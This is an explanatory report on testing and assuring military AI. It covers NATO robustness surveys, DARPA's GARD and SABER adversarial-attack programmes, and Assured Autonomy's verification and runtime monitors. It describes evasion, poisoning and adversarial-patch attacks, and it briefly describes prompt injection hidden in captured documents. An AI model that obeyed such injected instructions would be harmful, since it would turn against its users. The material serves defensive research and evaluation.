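A test for this condition has to measure recovery time as well as accuracy. Suppose one system falls from 95 to 70 per cent accuracy when the opponent changes tactics, then recovers steadily over ten days. Another falls from 95 to 60 per cent but recovers steadily over two days. The first loses 125 point-days of accuracy (½ × 25 × 10) and the second loses 35 (½ × 35 × 2). The second is better over a long campaign, but a commander who expects a decisive attack on the first day might prefer the first system.

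Average accuracy is a poor guide to robustness against an adversary, since a classifier that copes with 99 of 100 painted patterns fails if the crew finds the hundredth. Testers therefore have to state what the attacker knows and can change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) has published a taxonomy of such attacks, which, according to an OECD summary, covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive AI. The painted roof is an evasion attack, since it alters an input to a finished model, while the missile detector in the abstract is a case of manipulated training. A good score against one of these types of attack is weak evidence of robustness to the other.

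### What the survey can settle

The paper is mainly useful as a common vocabulary. If two allies want to combine their models, they can ask each other which of the six conditions they have tested, with what measure and on what data. They may find that one tested only for haze and the other only for attack, a difference they might miss if each simply called its model "robust".

The survey does not rank the measures by experiment. A navy that knows several methods can detect unusual images still does not know which works best on sonar recordings. Finding out would require testing them all on the same recordings, using a shared testbed like GARD's. A part-time task group is badly placed to maintain one.

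The paper also sets no pass mark, with good reason, because a single NATO threshold would be too strict for a classifier that sorts a queue of photographs or too lax for one that helps to aim a weapon. But IST-169 had also asked which criteria should be compulsory for commercial products, and a list of measures does not answer that. A buyer would need a specific requirement, for example that the classifier must find at least 90 per cent of trucks and raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 pictures when haze cuts visibility to two kilometres.

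Even with such requirements, six sets of scores may not show which model is best overall. One model might score 98 per cent on ordinary pictures and 20 per cent under attack, while another scores 95 and 45. The first is better for mapping roads after a flood, where nobody is attacking it, but the second may be better near an enemy. Adding the scores together would hide this trade-off, so the survey reasonably keeps the conditions separate.

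Common measures were still scarce when the group was due to finish. In August 2022, Granak and colleagues identified gaps in NATO's AI research, including limited work on robustness and on shared standards and metrics.

### A team on threats to AI systems

The STO's next step on AI security was an exploratory team of about 2023 that concentrated on adversarial action, led by Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville of MITRE. The team began work at a meeting in Paris in March and built on ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of the tactics attackers use against AI systems. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. More than 80 organisations had contributed to ATLAS by the time Trifiletti described the team.

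A catalogue of attacks helps a tester decide which attacks to try, and a survey of metrics helps the tester measure how much accuracy a model loses under them. The catalogue can also cover steps that a test of the model alone would miss, such as how an attacker gets access to the training data. Liaghati warned that traditional cybersecurity protects AI systems much less well than people assume.

The team wanted allies to share protected information about threats and weaknesses, improve their defences and develop exercises in which red teams attack AI systems with their owners' consent. But a nation that reports a weakness reveals something an enemy could use. MITRE's answer is to collect reports, remove the names and pass the lessons on, as a US aviation programme does with safety data from government and industry. However, an anonymous description of a weakness in a military classifier may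 still help an opponent, whereas airlines all gain when one of them reports a faulty procedure and have no opponent trying to use the report against them.

According to Trifiletti, the team could have grown into a three-year task group if interest lasted, but it is unclear whether it did. NATO had planned to use the team's findings in an update of the alliance's AI strategy, which came out in July 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). This does not show that the findings affected the text.

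### Measuring language models

In the revised strategy, NATO distinguishes between narrow AI, which performs a specific task, and models that can do many complex tasks. Robustness is harder to define for the second kind. The truck classifier performs one task, so its performance can be expressed as a single percentage. A large language model may both summarise reports and draft supply orders, and it can be robust at one task but not the other. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that US defence and intelligence agencies were concentrating on using such models to digest large amounts of text, including contracts, logistics data and intelligence reports.

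An STO exploratory team studied these models from December 2023 to December 2024, according to *SAS-HFM-ET-FM*, a notice from Belgium's Royal Military Academy. A task group, SAS-SCI-207, started on 25 January 2025 and is due to run until 27 January 2028. The two are probably connected, since they share a subject and the second began less than two months after the first ended.

SAS-SCI-207 has a more practical aim than the survey. According to the Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207*, the group's members are to develop a repeatable method that all NATO nations can use to assess and compare language technologies. They also plan to evaluate current models, study one application in depth and work out what computing facilities the nations would need to collaborate. If they succeed, two countries could run the same assessment on different models and compare the results directly.

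Some of the six conditions apply easily to language models. Testers can put a question in unfamiliar words, or ask about a new weapon that the training text did not cover. Consistency needs a stricter measure than average accuracy. Suppose a model answers each of five wordings of a question correctly 90 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). An officer who words a request slightly differently from a colleague may therefore get a different answer, despite the model's high average accuracy.

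Entropy also needs adapting, because a model can give the same answer in different words. If it writes "the bridge is closed" on one attempt and "traffic cannot cross the bridge" on the next, a program that compares the words will count two different answers. Testers have to group answers by meaning before they measure disagreement, and the grouping can introduce mistakes.

NIST's taxonomy also includes a newer form of attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model instructions that override its user's. The attacker can hide these instructions in a document. This matters for a model that summarises captured papers or foreign websites, because an opponent may have written the text. An assessment that uses only documents without hidden instructions would miss this weakness.

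Any scores the group obtained in 2025 will describe models that most users have replaced by 2028, so the testing procedure would stay useful for longer than the scores. The test questions may also lose their value quickly, because if the group publishes them, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later models will score well without being more robust. Keeping the questions behind a login would make the test useful for longer, but companies and independent researchers would find it harder to check.

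## What has DARPA built against deliberate deception of AI?

The STO's survey treats adversarial action as one of six conditions that can make a model fail. DARPA has created two dedicated programmes on it. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), tried to build defences that would work against many kinds of attack. In the later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), teams attack complete military vehicles and drones to find out how dangerous such attacks are outside the laboratory.

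### The problem GARD set out to solve

DARPA announced GARD in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), using the well-known example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Hava Siegelmann, the programme manager, said machine learning had to become "incapable of being deceived".

Existing defences were a long way from that. Researchers would publish a defence against a known attack, and others would soon publish an attack that got past it. DARPA wrote in its call for proposals that researchers were growing pessimistic because attacks seemed easier to invent than defences. It also noted theoretical work suggesting that deep neural networks would always be open to such attacks. DARPA still put the word "guaranteeing" in the programme's name, but acknowledged that a full guarantee might be impossible for the most widely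 used kind of model.

GARD's theorists were to find out what makes a model vulnerable, look for ways to measure how well robustness carries over to new situations, and work out how much protection a given amount of computing power could provide. DARPA also encouraged ideas from biology, such as the way an immune system remembers an attack and responds better to the next one, but it would judge any defence by its results.

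The defences had to work against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A crew trying to hide a truck from an image classifier may have a full copy of the model, may only be able to submit pictures and see the results, or may know almost nothing and have to practise on a substitute. DARPA stressed this last case because keeping a model secret does not protect it if a pattern that fools the substitute also fools the original. The programme covered both poisoning and evasion, in image files and with physical objects, and DARPA planned at least one real-world test in each phase. It excluded research that dealt only with detecting attacks, because an analyst who knows a picture has been tampered with still needs to know what is in it.

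### Training against the worst case

The leading defence at the time was adversarial training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues describe it as one search inside another. The inner search looks for the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer search looks for the model weights that keep the damage low:

minimise over *θ*: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximum over ‖*d*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*; *θ*), *y*) ]

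*θ* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss, *x* for a training picture with the correct label *y*, and *d* for a change no larger than the limit *ε*. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the unaltered pictures, without an inner search.

The exact maximum is usually too hard to compute, so developers approximate it. A program alters each picture in small steps that raise the loss, and brings the change back within the limit whenever it goes over. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, and the cycle repeats.

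This changes which model training favours. For example, one model might have an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary pictures and 3.0 on their worst altered versions, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training favours the first model, but adversarial training favours the second, even though it does worse when nobody is attacking.

The limit on an attacker's changes depends on how their size is measured. In a common test, each colour value in a picture, stored as a number from 0 to 255, may move by up to 8, so an attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly. DARPA valued adversarial training because it is designed to work against any method of finding such changes, including unpublished ones. But training was slow, and it protected a model only against changes that were small by the chosen measure. A painted roof changes some pixels completely and leaves the rest alone, so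 it falls outside the limit.

GARD funded attempts to improve adversarial training. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), which the programme partly funded, was about reducing the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with robustness. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) was about broadening the protection.

### A guarantee with a radius

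Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing can prove that a stronger attack will fail, provided the attack changes the picture by no more than a stated amount. It makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, has the model label them all and takes the most common label as the answer.

Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the winning label, and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the picture by less than

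*R* = (*σ*/2) (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives about 1.28 for a probability of 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. If *σ* is 0.5, *pA* is 0.9 and *pB* is 0.1, then *R* = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

If the attacker shifts the picture by a distance *r*, the cloud of noisy copies shifts too, but it still overlaps much of the old cloud. The proof uses the amount of overlap to limit how much the votes can change. In the worst case, the winner's score falls by *r*/*σ* standard deviations and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. At a distance of 0.3, "truck" could fall from 90 to about 75 per cent of the votes and "bus" could rise from 10 to about 25. At 0.64 both could reach 50 per cent, so the guarantee ends there.

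Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads a change equal to the guaranteed radius of 0.64 evenly over them can alter each by less than half a step on the 255-step scale. Changing every value in a patch of 100 by 100 pixels by half the full range produces a distance of about 87, more than 130 times that radius. The guarantee is valid within its radius, but it does not cover an attack such as a painted roof.

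More noise does not necessarily increase the radius. If *σ* doubles to 1 but the model labels only 70 per cent of the noisy copies "truck" and the other 30 per cent "bus", the radius falls to about 0.52. The method also requires running the model many times on each picture. Testers estimate the two probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee comes with a stated level of confidence. Smoothing can also certify a wrong label, for example if the model consistently classifies a shed as a truck.

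*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* came out in February 2019, before applicants to GARD had submitted their full proposals, and GARD did not fund it. Researchers in the programme built on the result. For example, the 2021 work on joint space training cites it. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland had adapted the idea to patches by 2020, and later worked on a GARD-funded defence.

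### Four public tools for testing defences

In December 2021, DARPA publicly released a set of evaluation tools that Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research had worked on (DARPA, 2021). Bruce Draper, who by then managed GARD, compared the release with practice in cryptography, where designers publish their methods so that others can try to break them.

The main tool is Armory, the testbed that DARPA requested in its call for proposals. Researchers use it to test a defended model against known attacks in a set scenario, then change the scenario and test it again. Because the software fixes the conditions, another laboratory can repeat the experiment and should get the same result.

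Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of code for attacking and defending models. DARPA did not create ART, which began as a way for academics to share their work, but GARD added datasets and evaluation methods to it. ART also covers attacks that copy a model or reveal facts about its training data, which DARPA had excluded from GARD's research.

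APRICOT is a collection of 1,011 photographs for testing defences against adversarial patches, printed patterns that confuse an object detector. Unlike a classifier, a detector also has to locate the objects in a picture. The patches were meant to make a detector report something that was not there, such as a person or a suitcase. In *APRICOT* (2019), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues at MITRE describe how 20 volunteers photographed the 60 patches in public places in the summer of 2019, before GARD's planned start that December. The pictures vary in distance, angle and light.

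Braunegg and colleagues also digitally inserted the patches into other pictures and compared the results. The table shows how often three common detectors reported any false object at the patch and how often they reported the object the patch was meant to imitate.

| Detector | Any false object, digital | Any false object, photographed | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
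| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 38% | 24% | 11% |
| SSD | 65% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 31% | 27% | 4% |

The attacks were much weaker when the patches were printed and photographed, but some of the drop came from the patches' smaller size. The digital patches filled 5 to 25 per cent of the picture, while the photographed ones typically filled about 2 per cent, and larger patches worked better. A printed patch can still work on a detector its designer did not have. Patches designed for Faster R-CNN made RetinaNet report some false object in 34 per cent of photographs.

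The fourth tool is teaching material from Google Research. It contains defences known to be broken, each based on an idea that researchers often try. Students attack a defence, find out why it fails and learn to look for the same fault in new work. DARPA said that researchers often believed a defence would work against a range of attacks when a slight variation could defeat it.

### Why the attacker must know the defence

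A test that uses only old attacks can make a weak defence look strong. For example, one common defence blurs or compresses a picture before the model processes it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. This can defeat a pattern designed for a model without this defence, but an attacker who knows about the defence will design a pattern that survives it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and a military opponent has good reason to try one.

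Such tests were rare in 2017 but almost universal by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences to see whether better testing had produced better defences. They got around all thirteen, and found that most added no robustness at all. Nearly all of the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but many had reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without fitting it to their own.

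Some of the defences had only made attacks harder to find. An attacker's program usually calculates which small change to an image would raise the model's loss. If a defence scrambles that calculation, the program reports failure even though a damaging image still exists, and another search method may find it. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new mathematics for their attacks, which were simpler than those in the original papers. They concluded that no automatic procedure could replace a person who studies the particular defence. They judged the evidence for the thirteen defences worthless, but did not claim the same of the ideas behind them.

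GARD's rule that teams should not invent new attacks would have been a serious flaw if it had stopped evaluators from fitting known attacks to each defence. DARPA allowed the testbed team to adapt published attacks to the scenarios, and Tramèr and colleagues' results suggest that careful adaptation matters more than novelty. However, even a large software library cannot do this adaptation by itself.

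### A defence that covers up patches

One GARD-funded team tested its own defence in this way. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) protects object detectors by finding an adversarial patch and blacking it out before the detector processes the image.

A small neural network first marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. The researchers trained it on pictures with patches, then on new patches designed to fool the network itself. An attacker may still trick it into marking only part of a patch, so a further step fills in the shape. If the patch is a square of a known size, the program covers every position that roughly agrees with the marked pixels. There is a proof that this hides the whole patch if the network's marking is accurate enough, but nobody has proved that it will be.

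The team ran one experiment on COCO, which contains everyday scenes, and another on xView, which contains overhead images much like those the truck classifier has to label. Both experiments used 1,000 test images, each with one 100-by-100-pixel patch. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

| Pictures | Defence | No attack | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
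|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| COCO | Image compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| COCO | Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| COCO | Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| xView | None | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| xView | Image compression | 23.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| xView | Adversarial training | 22.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| xView | Segment and Complete | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

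The last column matters because compression seemed to recover most of the lost performance on COCO until the attacker took it into account. Segment and Complete lost only about one point when the attacker did the same, and it did not reduce performance when there was no attack.

These scores allow a rough, unofficial comparison with DARPA's targets. On COCO the defence recovered 29.6 of the 34.6 points lost, a ratio of 0.86, and on xView the ratio was 0.77. Its gain was about seven times that of adversarial training on COCO and nine times on xView. Both results would pass the second-phase thresholds for images, which were 0.7 for recovery and 2 for gain relative to adversarial training, but would miss the final recovery target of 0.95. DARPA's own tests used other scenarios, and the second phase was to add several sensors and combined attacks.

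Most of the improvement on COCO came from training the network against patches designed to fool it. With a simpler training set and no shape-filling, the defence scored 18.7 against an informed attacker, hardly better than adversarial training. Training against the designed patches raised the score to 40.5, and shape-filling raised it to 44.0. The defence also worked against circular, elliptical and rectangular patches, although the shape-filling step assumed square ones. It was less effective against fainter patches, because the network had trouble detecting them.

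Liu and colleagues also used APRICOT to test the defence on real photographs. The defence reduced the number of pictures in which the detector reported the patch's intended object from 11 of 138 (7.97 per cent) to three (2.17 per cent). These counts are too small for a precise estimate. The volunteers had photographed the patches two years earlier, so this did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Adversarial training did slightly worse in this test than no defence.

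Blacking out a patch works best when the patch is beside the object. If the truck crew paints the entire roof, the defence may find the paint and black out the truck too. The analyst would then be warned that something was there but have no label for it. DARPA had said that detection alone was not enough.

### How GARD ended, and the best scores since

DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal year 2024. In March 2024 Matt Turek, by then deputy director of the office that ran it, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences against physical attacks and noise added to data. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's central AI office. In the remarks it quotes, Turek mentioned algorithms and open-source tools but no general theory.

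DARPA does not appear to have published final scores for the recovery and improvement targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether any team reached 0.95 or came near the hundredfold improvement in sound and video.

The public leaderboard RobustBench gives an indirect answer. It ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Its most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best model in the July 2026 review *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) labels 93.6 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.28 per cent under attack. None of the 98 models listed dates from after 2024, so the top score on this leaderboard did not change in 2025.

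The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5 per cent of the pictures right when there is no attack. If the attack would reduce that accuracy to zero, the best defended model recovers about 76 per cent of the loss. The defended model would have to score above 94.5 per cent under attack to meet GARD's final target.

The defence also makes models less accurate on ordinary pictures. The defended model's error rate of 6.4 per cent is nearly thirteen times the 0.5 per cent of the best undefended model, though part of that difference comes from the models' different designs. Bunzel compared all the defended models on this test with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, and found that the defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied pictures, the average gap was 8.5 points.

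Smaller models do much worse under attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents a new add-on for adversarial training and compares it with others. One of these, also from 2026, correctly classifies 86.4 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images when used on a mid-sized network. Its accuracy falls to 60.4 per cent under the weakest attack in the comparison and below 50 per cent under the strongest. The new method does better than this one in the hardest tests but loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

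These figures are upper limits, since an expert studying a particular model might find attacks that a standard set misses. They also concern tiny changes to tiny pictures, one of the easiest settings to define. On the public evidence, GARD produced useful tools and at least one strong defence against patches, but nobody has yet guaranteed a practical vision system's robustness against deception. The methods with a proof either cover only small changes or depend on a condition that an attacker will try to break.

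### Why SABER attacks whole systems

These laboratory results show that attacks can work, but give a commander little idea of how often they would work in battle. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers mostly run their demonstrations with complete control over the data and full access to the model. An enemy would first have to get that access. The attack would then have to work despite weather, glare, movement, the camera's internal processing and the system's other sensors.

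Laboratory tests may therefore overstate the danger, and the fall in APRICOT's figures between digital and photographed patches supports that view. But the tests may also miss attacks that go beyond the model's input. A drone's model depends on sensors, databases, training software and the links that deliver updates, and an enemy may be able to attack through any of them. Combining a computer intrusion with radio interference or a physical decoy could do more harm than any of them alone. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, says that researchers have not fully explored such combinations. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the risk to AI systems on the battlefield is "largely unknown".

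DARPA therefore shifted from studying models to studying complete systems. It had excluded military systems and new attacks from GARD, but SABER needs both. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells prospective applicants that the programme "is not interested in defense". Its teams will report what they find to the systems' owners but are not responsible for repairing the faults.

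This division is reasonable because defences cost money, use computing power and often reduce accuracy, and a ministry cannot choose sensibly among them until it knows which attacks are practical. Armed forces already test conventional cybersecurity by having a red team attack a system in realistic conditions, but DARPA found no comparable practice for AI. Still, finding a weakness protects nobody until someone fixes it, and GARD's results suggest that fixing it may be harder than finding it.

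### SABER's teams and exercises

SABER has three groups of participants. Companies and research organisations develop the attack techniques, and one of them combines the techniques into a single toolkit. Teams that already build autonomous vehicles for DARPA or the armed forces lend their systems for testing. A government team plans the exercises, uses the toolkit and judges the results. The attack developers and the government team form the red team.

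DARPA planned two nine-month exercises within a 24-month programme. The first uses ground vehicles that drive themselves across open country, and the red team succeeds if it slows the vehicles down. The second uses small helicopter-type drones and measures whether they complete missions such as reconnaissance. The tests cover models that interpret sensor data, not the generative models behind chatbots. The red team will start with no passwords or prepared entry points, though the organisers will vary how much it knows about the system.

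Each exercise contains four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team may use only existing tools, which gives a baseline. DARPA scores the team with the formula

*R* = 1 / (*θP* × *P* + *θT* × *T* + *θC* × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, put on a common scale. The three weights, marked *θ*, add up to one and set how much each item counts. A lower *P*, *T* or *C* gives a higher score. DARPA wants *R* to exceed the baseline by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the last.

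A team can reach these goals without doing any more damage. Suppose a vehicle slows from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, so that *P* is 0.5, and all three items have equal weight. If *T* and *C* are both 0.8, the score is 1.43. If the team later needs less time and money, and *T* and *C* fall to 0.5, the score rises by 40 per cent to 2.0, even though the vehicle still slows to 10 kilometres an hour. The measure is reasonable because an enemy does benefit from attacks that take less time and money, but a reader needs the three parts separately to understand the result.

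DARPA hypothesises that a red team with the new tools will assess a system better than a team without them. But by the last experiment, the team will also have spent nine months learning about the system. The published plan has no second team that gains the same experience with only the old tools, so any improvement may come partly from practice.

Successful attacks will also be easier to interpret than failed ones. A vehicle that stops in front of a decoy has a weakness, but if it drives on, the system may be robust or the red team may have run out of time or ideas. DARPA chose vehicles that differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement so that the lessons would apply to other equipment, though two kinds of vehicle are still a small sample.

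DARPA published its call in March 2025 but, according to official notices, did not make the awards to BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin until 1 February 2026. Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract in May to develop techniques for attacks in the physical world and take part in field tests. If the 24 months began in February 2026, the first exercise should be under way by the end of that year and the programme should finish in early 2028.

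DARPA does not appear to have published results from any of the experiments. It may never publish the most important results, because a list of working attacks on military vehicles would help an enemy. Participants in the exercises need a Secret security clearance or higher, and performers need DARPA's permission to publish. Anyone can download GARD's testbed and check a defence, but outsiders will probably have to rely on whatever summary of SABER the agency chooses to release.

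## How far can either show that a learning system is safe?

GARD and SABER deal with attacks by opponents, but a vehicle with learned software can also cause an accident when nobody is attacking it. DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017 to address this problem. At about the same time, specialists at an STO meeting concluded that AI had become too complex for formal proof.

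### Why ordinary certification fails

Before an aircraft can carry new software, its makers have to convince a regulator that the software is safe. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the programme's website, civil certification assumes that makers can completely specify a component's correct behaviour and verify it before the component enters service. The armed forces refer to the same civil processes when they buy aircraft.

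Engineers rely on two checks in particular. They trace each part of the code to a requirement, so a line that sounds a warning below 500 feet must correspond to a requirement for that warning. They also measure how much of the code their tests have run, because an untested line could do something nobody intended. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains why neither check works for a neural network. No single weight or line of code corresponds to a requirement. Tests also reach 100 per cent coverage too easily, because a network performs largely the same calculations on every input. Testing the network on one photograph may run all the code, but it gives engineers almost no evidence of how the network will handle other photographs.

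Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, call neural-network control systems "difficult or impossible to certify" under US military airworthiness criteria. They attribute this to the networks' complexity and the possibility that some will keep learning in use. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, existing methods assume that a system stops learning once it enters service. Engineers also developed the standards mainly for systems with a person in the loop.

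### Continual assurance

DARPA treated approval as provisional. In what it calls continual assurance, engineers establish at design time that a system is safe and works correctly, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that judgement in operation as the system and its surroundings change. The programme applied this to vehicles and other machines with learning-enabled components. These are parts whose behaviour comes from a learning process, such as camera software that learned from labelled pictures or a steering program that learned by trial and error.

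Engineers might approve an unmanned aircraft to taxi by day on dry tarmac. If it starts to rain, the evidence behind the approval no longer applies, and the aircraft has to detect the change and slow down or stop. Engineers therefore need evidence from proofs and simulations before the aircraft enters service, and a way to check during operation that this evidence still applies.

### Proving what a network can output

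A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a statement is true of every input in a stated set. Consider one unit of a neural network, which computes

*u* = max(0, 2*a* − *b*)

Suppose *a* can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, *b* can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, and safety requires that the output *u* never exceeds 1.2. The output is largest when *a* is as large and *b* as small as possible, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, so it always stays below the limit. No number of tests could establish this, because there are infinitely many pairs of inputs. If the limit were 1.0, the same calculation would produce a counterexample, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1.

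The bounds become less exact when units feed into one another. Add a second unit, *v* = max(0, *a* + *b*), whose output lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and a third that computes

*w* = max(0, *u* − *v*)

A program that tracks only the two ranges combines the highest *u* with the lowest *v* and calculates an upper bound for *w* of 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. But *w* cannot reach 0.6, because *u* reaches 1.1 only if *a* is 0.6, and *v* falls to 0.5 only if *a* is 0.4. The true maximum is 0.4. If the safety limit were 0.5, the network would be safe but the program could not prove it. Errors of this kind accumulate from layer to layer, until the bounds are too wide to prove anything useful.

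Better tools carry formulas forward as well as ranges. Here *u* and *v* are always positive, so *u* − *v* is *a* − 2*b*, which gives the correct maximum. The third unit is harder because *a* − 2*b* ranges from −0.2 to 0.4, so the unit outputs zero for some inputs and follows the formula for others. No single straight-line formula describes both cases. A tool can enclose the bend between two straight lines, which loosens the bounds again, or it can treat the two cases separately, which is exact but doubles the work.

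With 20 such undecided units there are up to about a million cases, and with 40 up to about a trillion. Checking a trillion cases at a million a second would take nearly two weeks. Good tools can rule out many cases together, so they rarely reach the worst case, but large networks can have many thousands of undecided units. Cutting the input ranges into smaller pieces also tightens the bounds. Cutting the ranges of five inputs into ten pieces each gives 100,000 combinations, which is manageable, but a photograph with 150,528 colour values has far too many inputs for this method.

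Even so, proofs about small networks can reveal real faults. Cofer and two colleagues used the tool Marabou to examine a Boeing network for avoiding mid-air collisions. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

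That network works with positions and directions, so engineers can state in numbers what it must do. They cannot do the same for the truck classifier, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a truck. Usually they can prove only that the label stays the same when the pixels of a particular photograph change slightly. GARD's guarantees against small attacks have the same limit.

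One way around this is to reason about the whole vehicle. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) takes this approach with TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses a picture of a taxiway to estimate the aircraft's heading angle and its distance from the centre line. A controller uses these two estimates to steer the aircraft. The method derives the conditions the estimates must meet for the aircraft to stay safe, so nobody has to define the correct response to every possible picture. But someone still has to show that the estimates meet those conditions on a real taxiway.

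### Searching for failures in simulation

When engineers cannot produce a proof, they can look for failures by running the whole vehicle in a simulator. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a toolkit called VerifAI for this kind of analysis. It uses formal models of the system and a formal statement of what it should do.

A tester might describe an airfield at any time between dawn and dusk, with varying cloud and a parked vehicle somewhere on the taxiway. A program generates scenes that fit the description, runs the aircraft in each one and measures how close it comes to an accident. The program can then concentrate on the conditions that bring the aircraft closest to one.

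Directing the search matters because random runs easily miss rare failures. If a dangerous combination of low sun and wet tarmac occurs in one run in 100,000, 10,000 random runs have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. In *DARPA Assured Autonomy*, Vardhan lists a method for finding rare failures in learned controllers among the programme's results.

A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence. Three million random runs without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in a million, but only in the simulator. A directed search does not support that calculation, because its runs are not a random sample. If the simulator renders wet tarmac badly, neither kind of search is much evidence of how the system would perform on a real airfield in the rain.

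### Monitors that take over

A runtime monitor is software that watches a system in operation and reacts when the conditions for safe behaviour no longer hold. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes how such a monitor can limit the harm a faulty network does. The network normally controls the vehicle. If the monitor detects unsafe or unexpected behaviour, it switches control to a simpler program, which might just apply the brakes. The arrangement follows ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft with complex software.

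This approach is attractive because engineers have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, rather than that the network is safe. These three parts can be ordinary software with traceable requirements. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but the rest of the system should prevent an accident.

This depends on the monitor reacting in time. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second, its monitor needs half a second to recognise an obstacle, and its brakes need 10 metres to stop it. The aircraft travels 12.5 metres before stopping, so if the camera first shows the obstacle 10 metres away, the monitor will react too late even if it makes no mistakes. The backup also has to be safe. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its backup must be able to keep flying it.

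Another kind of monitor checks whether the network is receiving inputs like those it learned from. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes monitors that use inductive conformal prediction, a method that compares each new input with a set of ordinary examples kept for the purpose. The program gives every example a score for strangeness. If *n* is the number of examples and *k* is how many are at least as strange as the new input, it calculates

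*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

If four of 999 ordinary pictures are at least as strange as the new one, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new picture came from the same source as the others, a value this low would occur at most once in 200 pictures. If an engineer sets the alarm at 0.01, therefore, no more than about 1 per cent of ordinary pictures will set it off.

That is still too many for a camera that takes ten pictures a second, since it allows six false alarms a minute. A practical monitor has to combine evidence from several pictures before it stops the vehicle. The guarantee also covers only ordinary pictures, not the share of strange ones the monitor will catch. Vanderbilt's team therefore aimed to keep both false alarms and missed problems very low.

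### Assurance cases that change in operation

An ordinary assurance case is a document that engineers finish before a system enters service. Researchers in Assured Autonomy wanted a dynamic version that draws some of its evidence from the vehicle while it is running. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) proposes assurance measures, which are estimates, calculated during operation, of how confident one can be that the system has a stated property.

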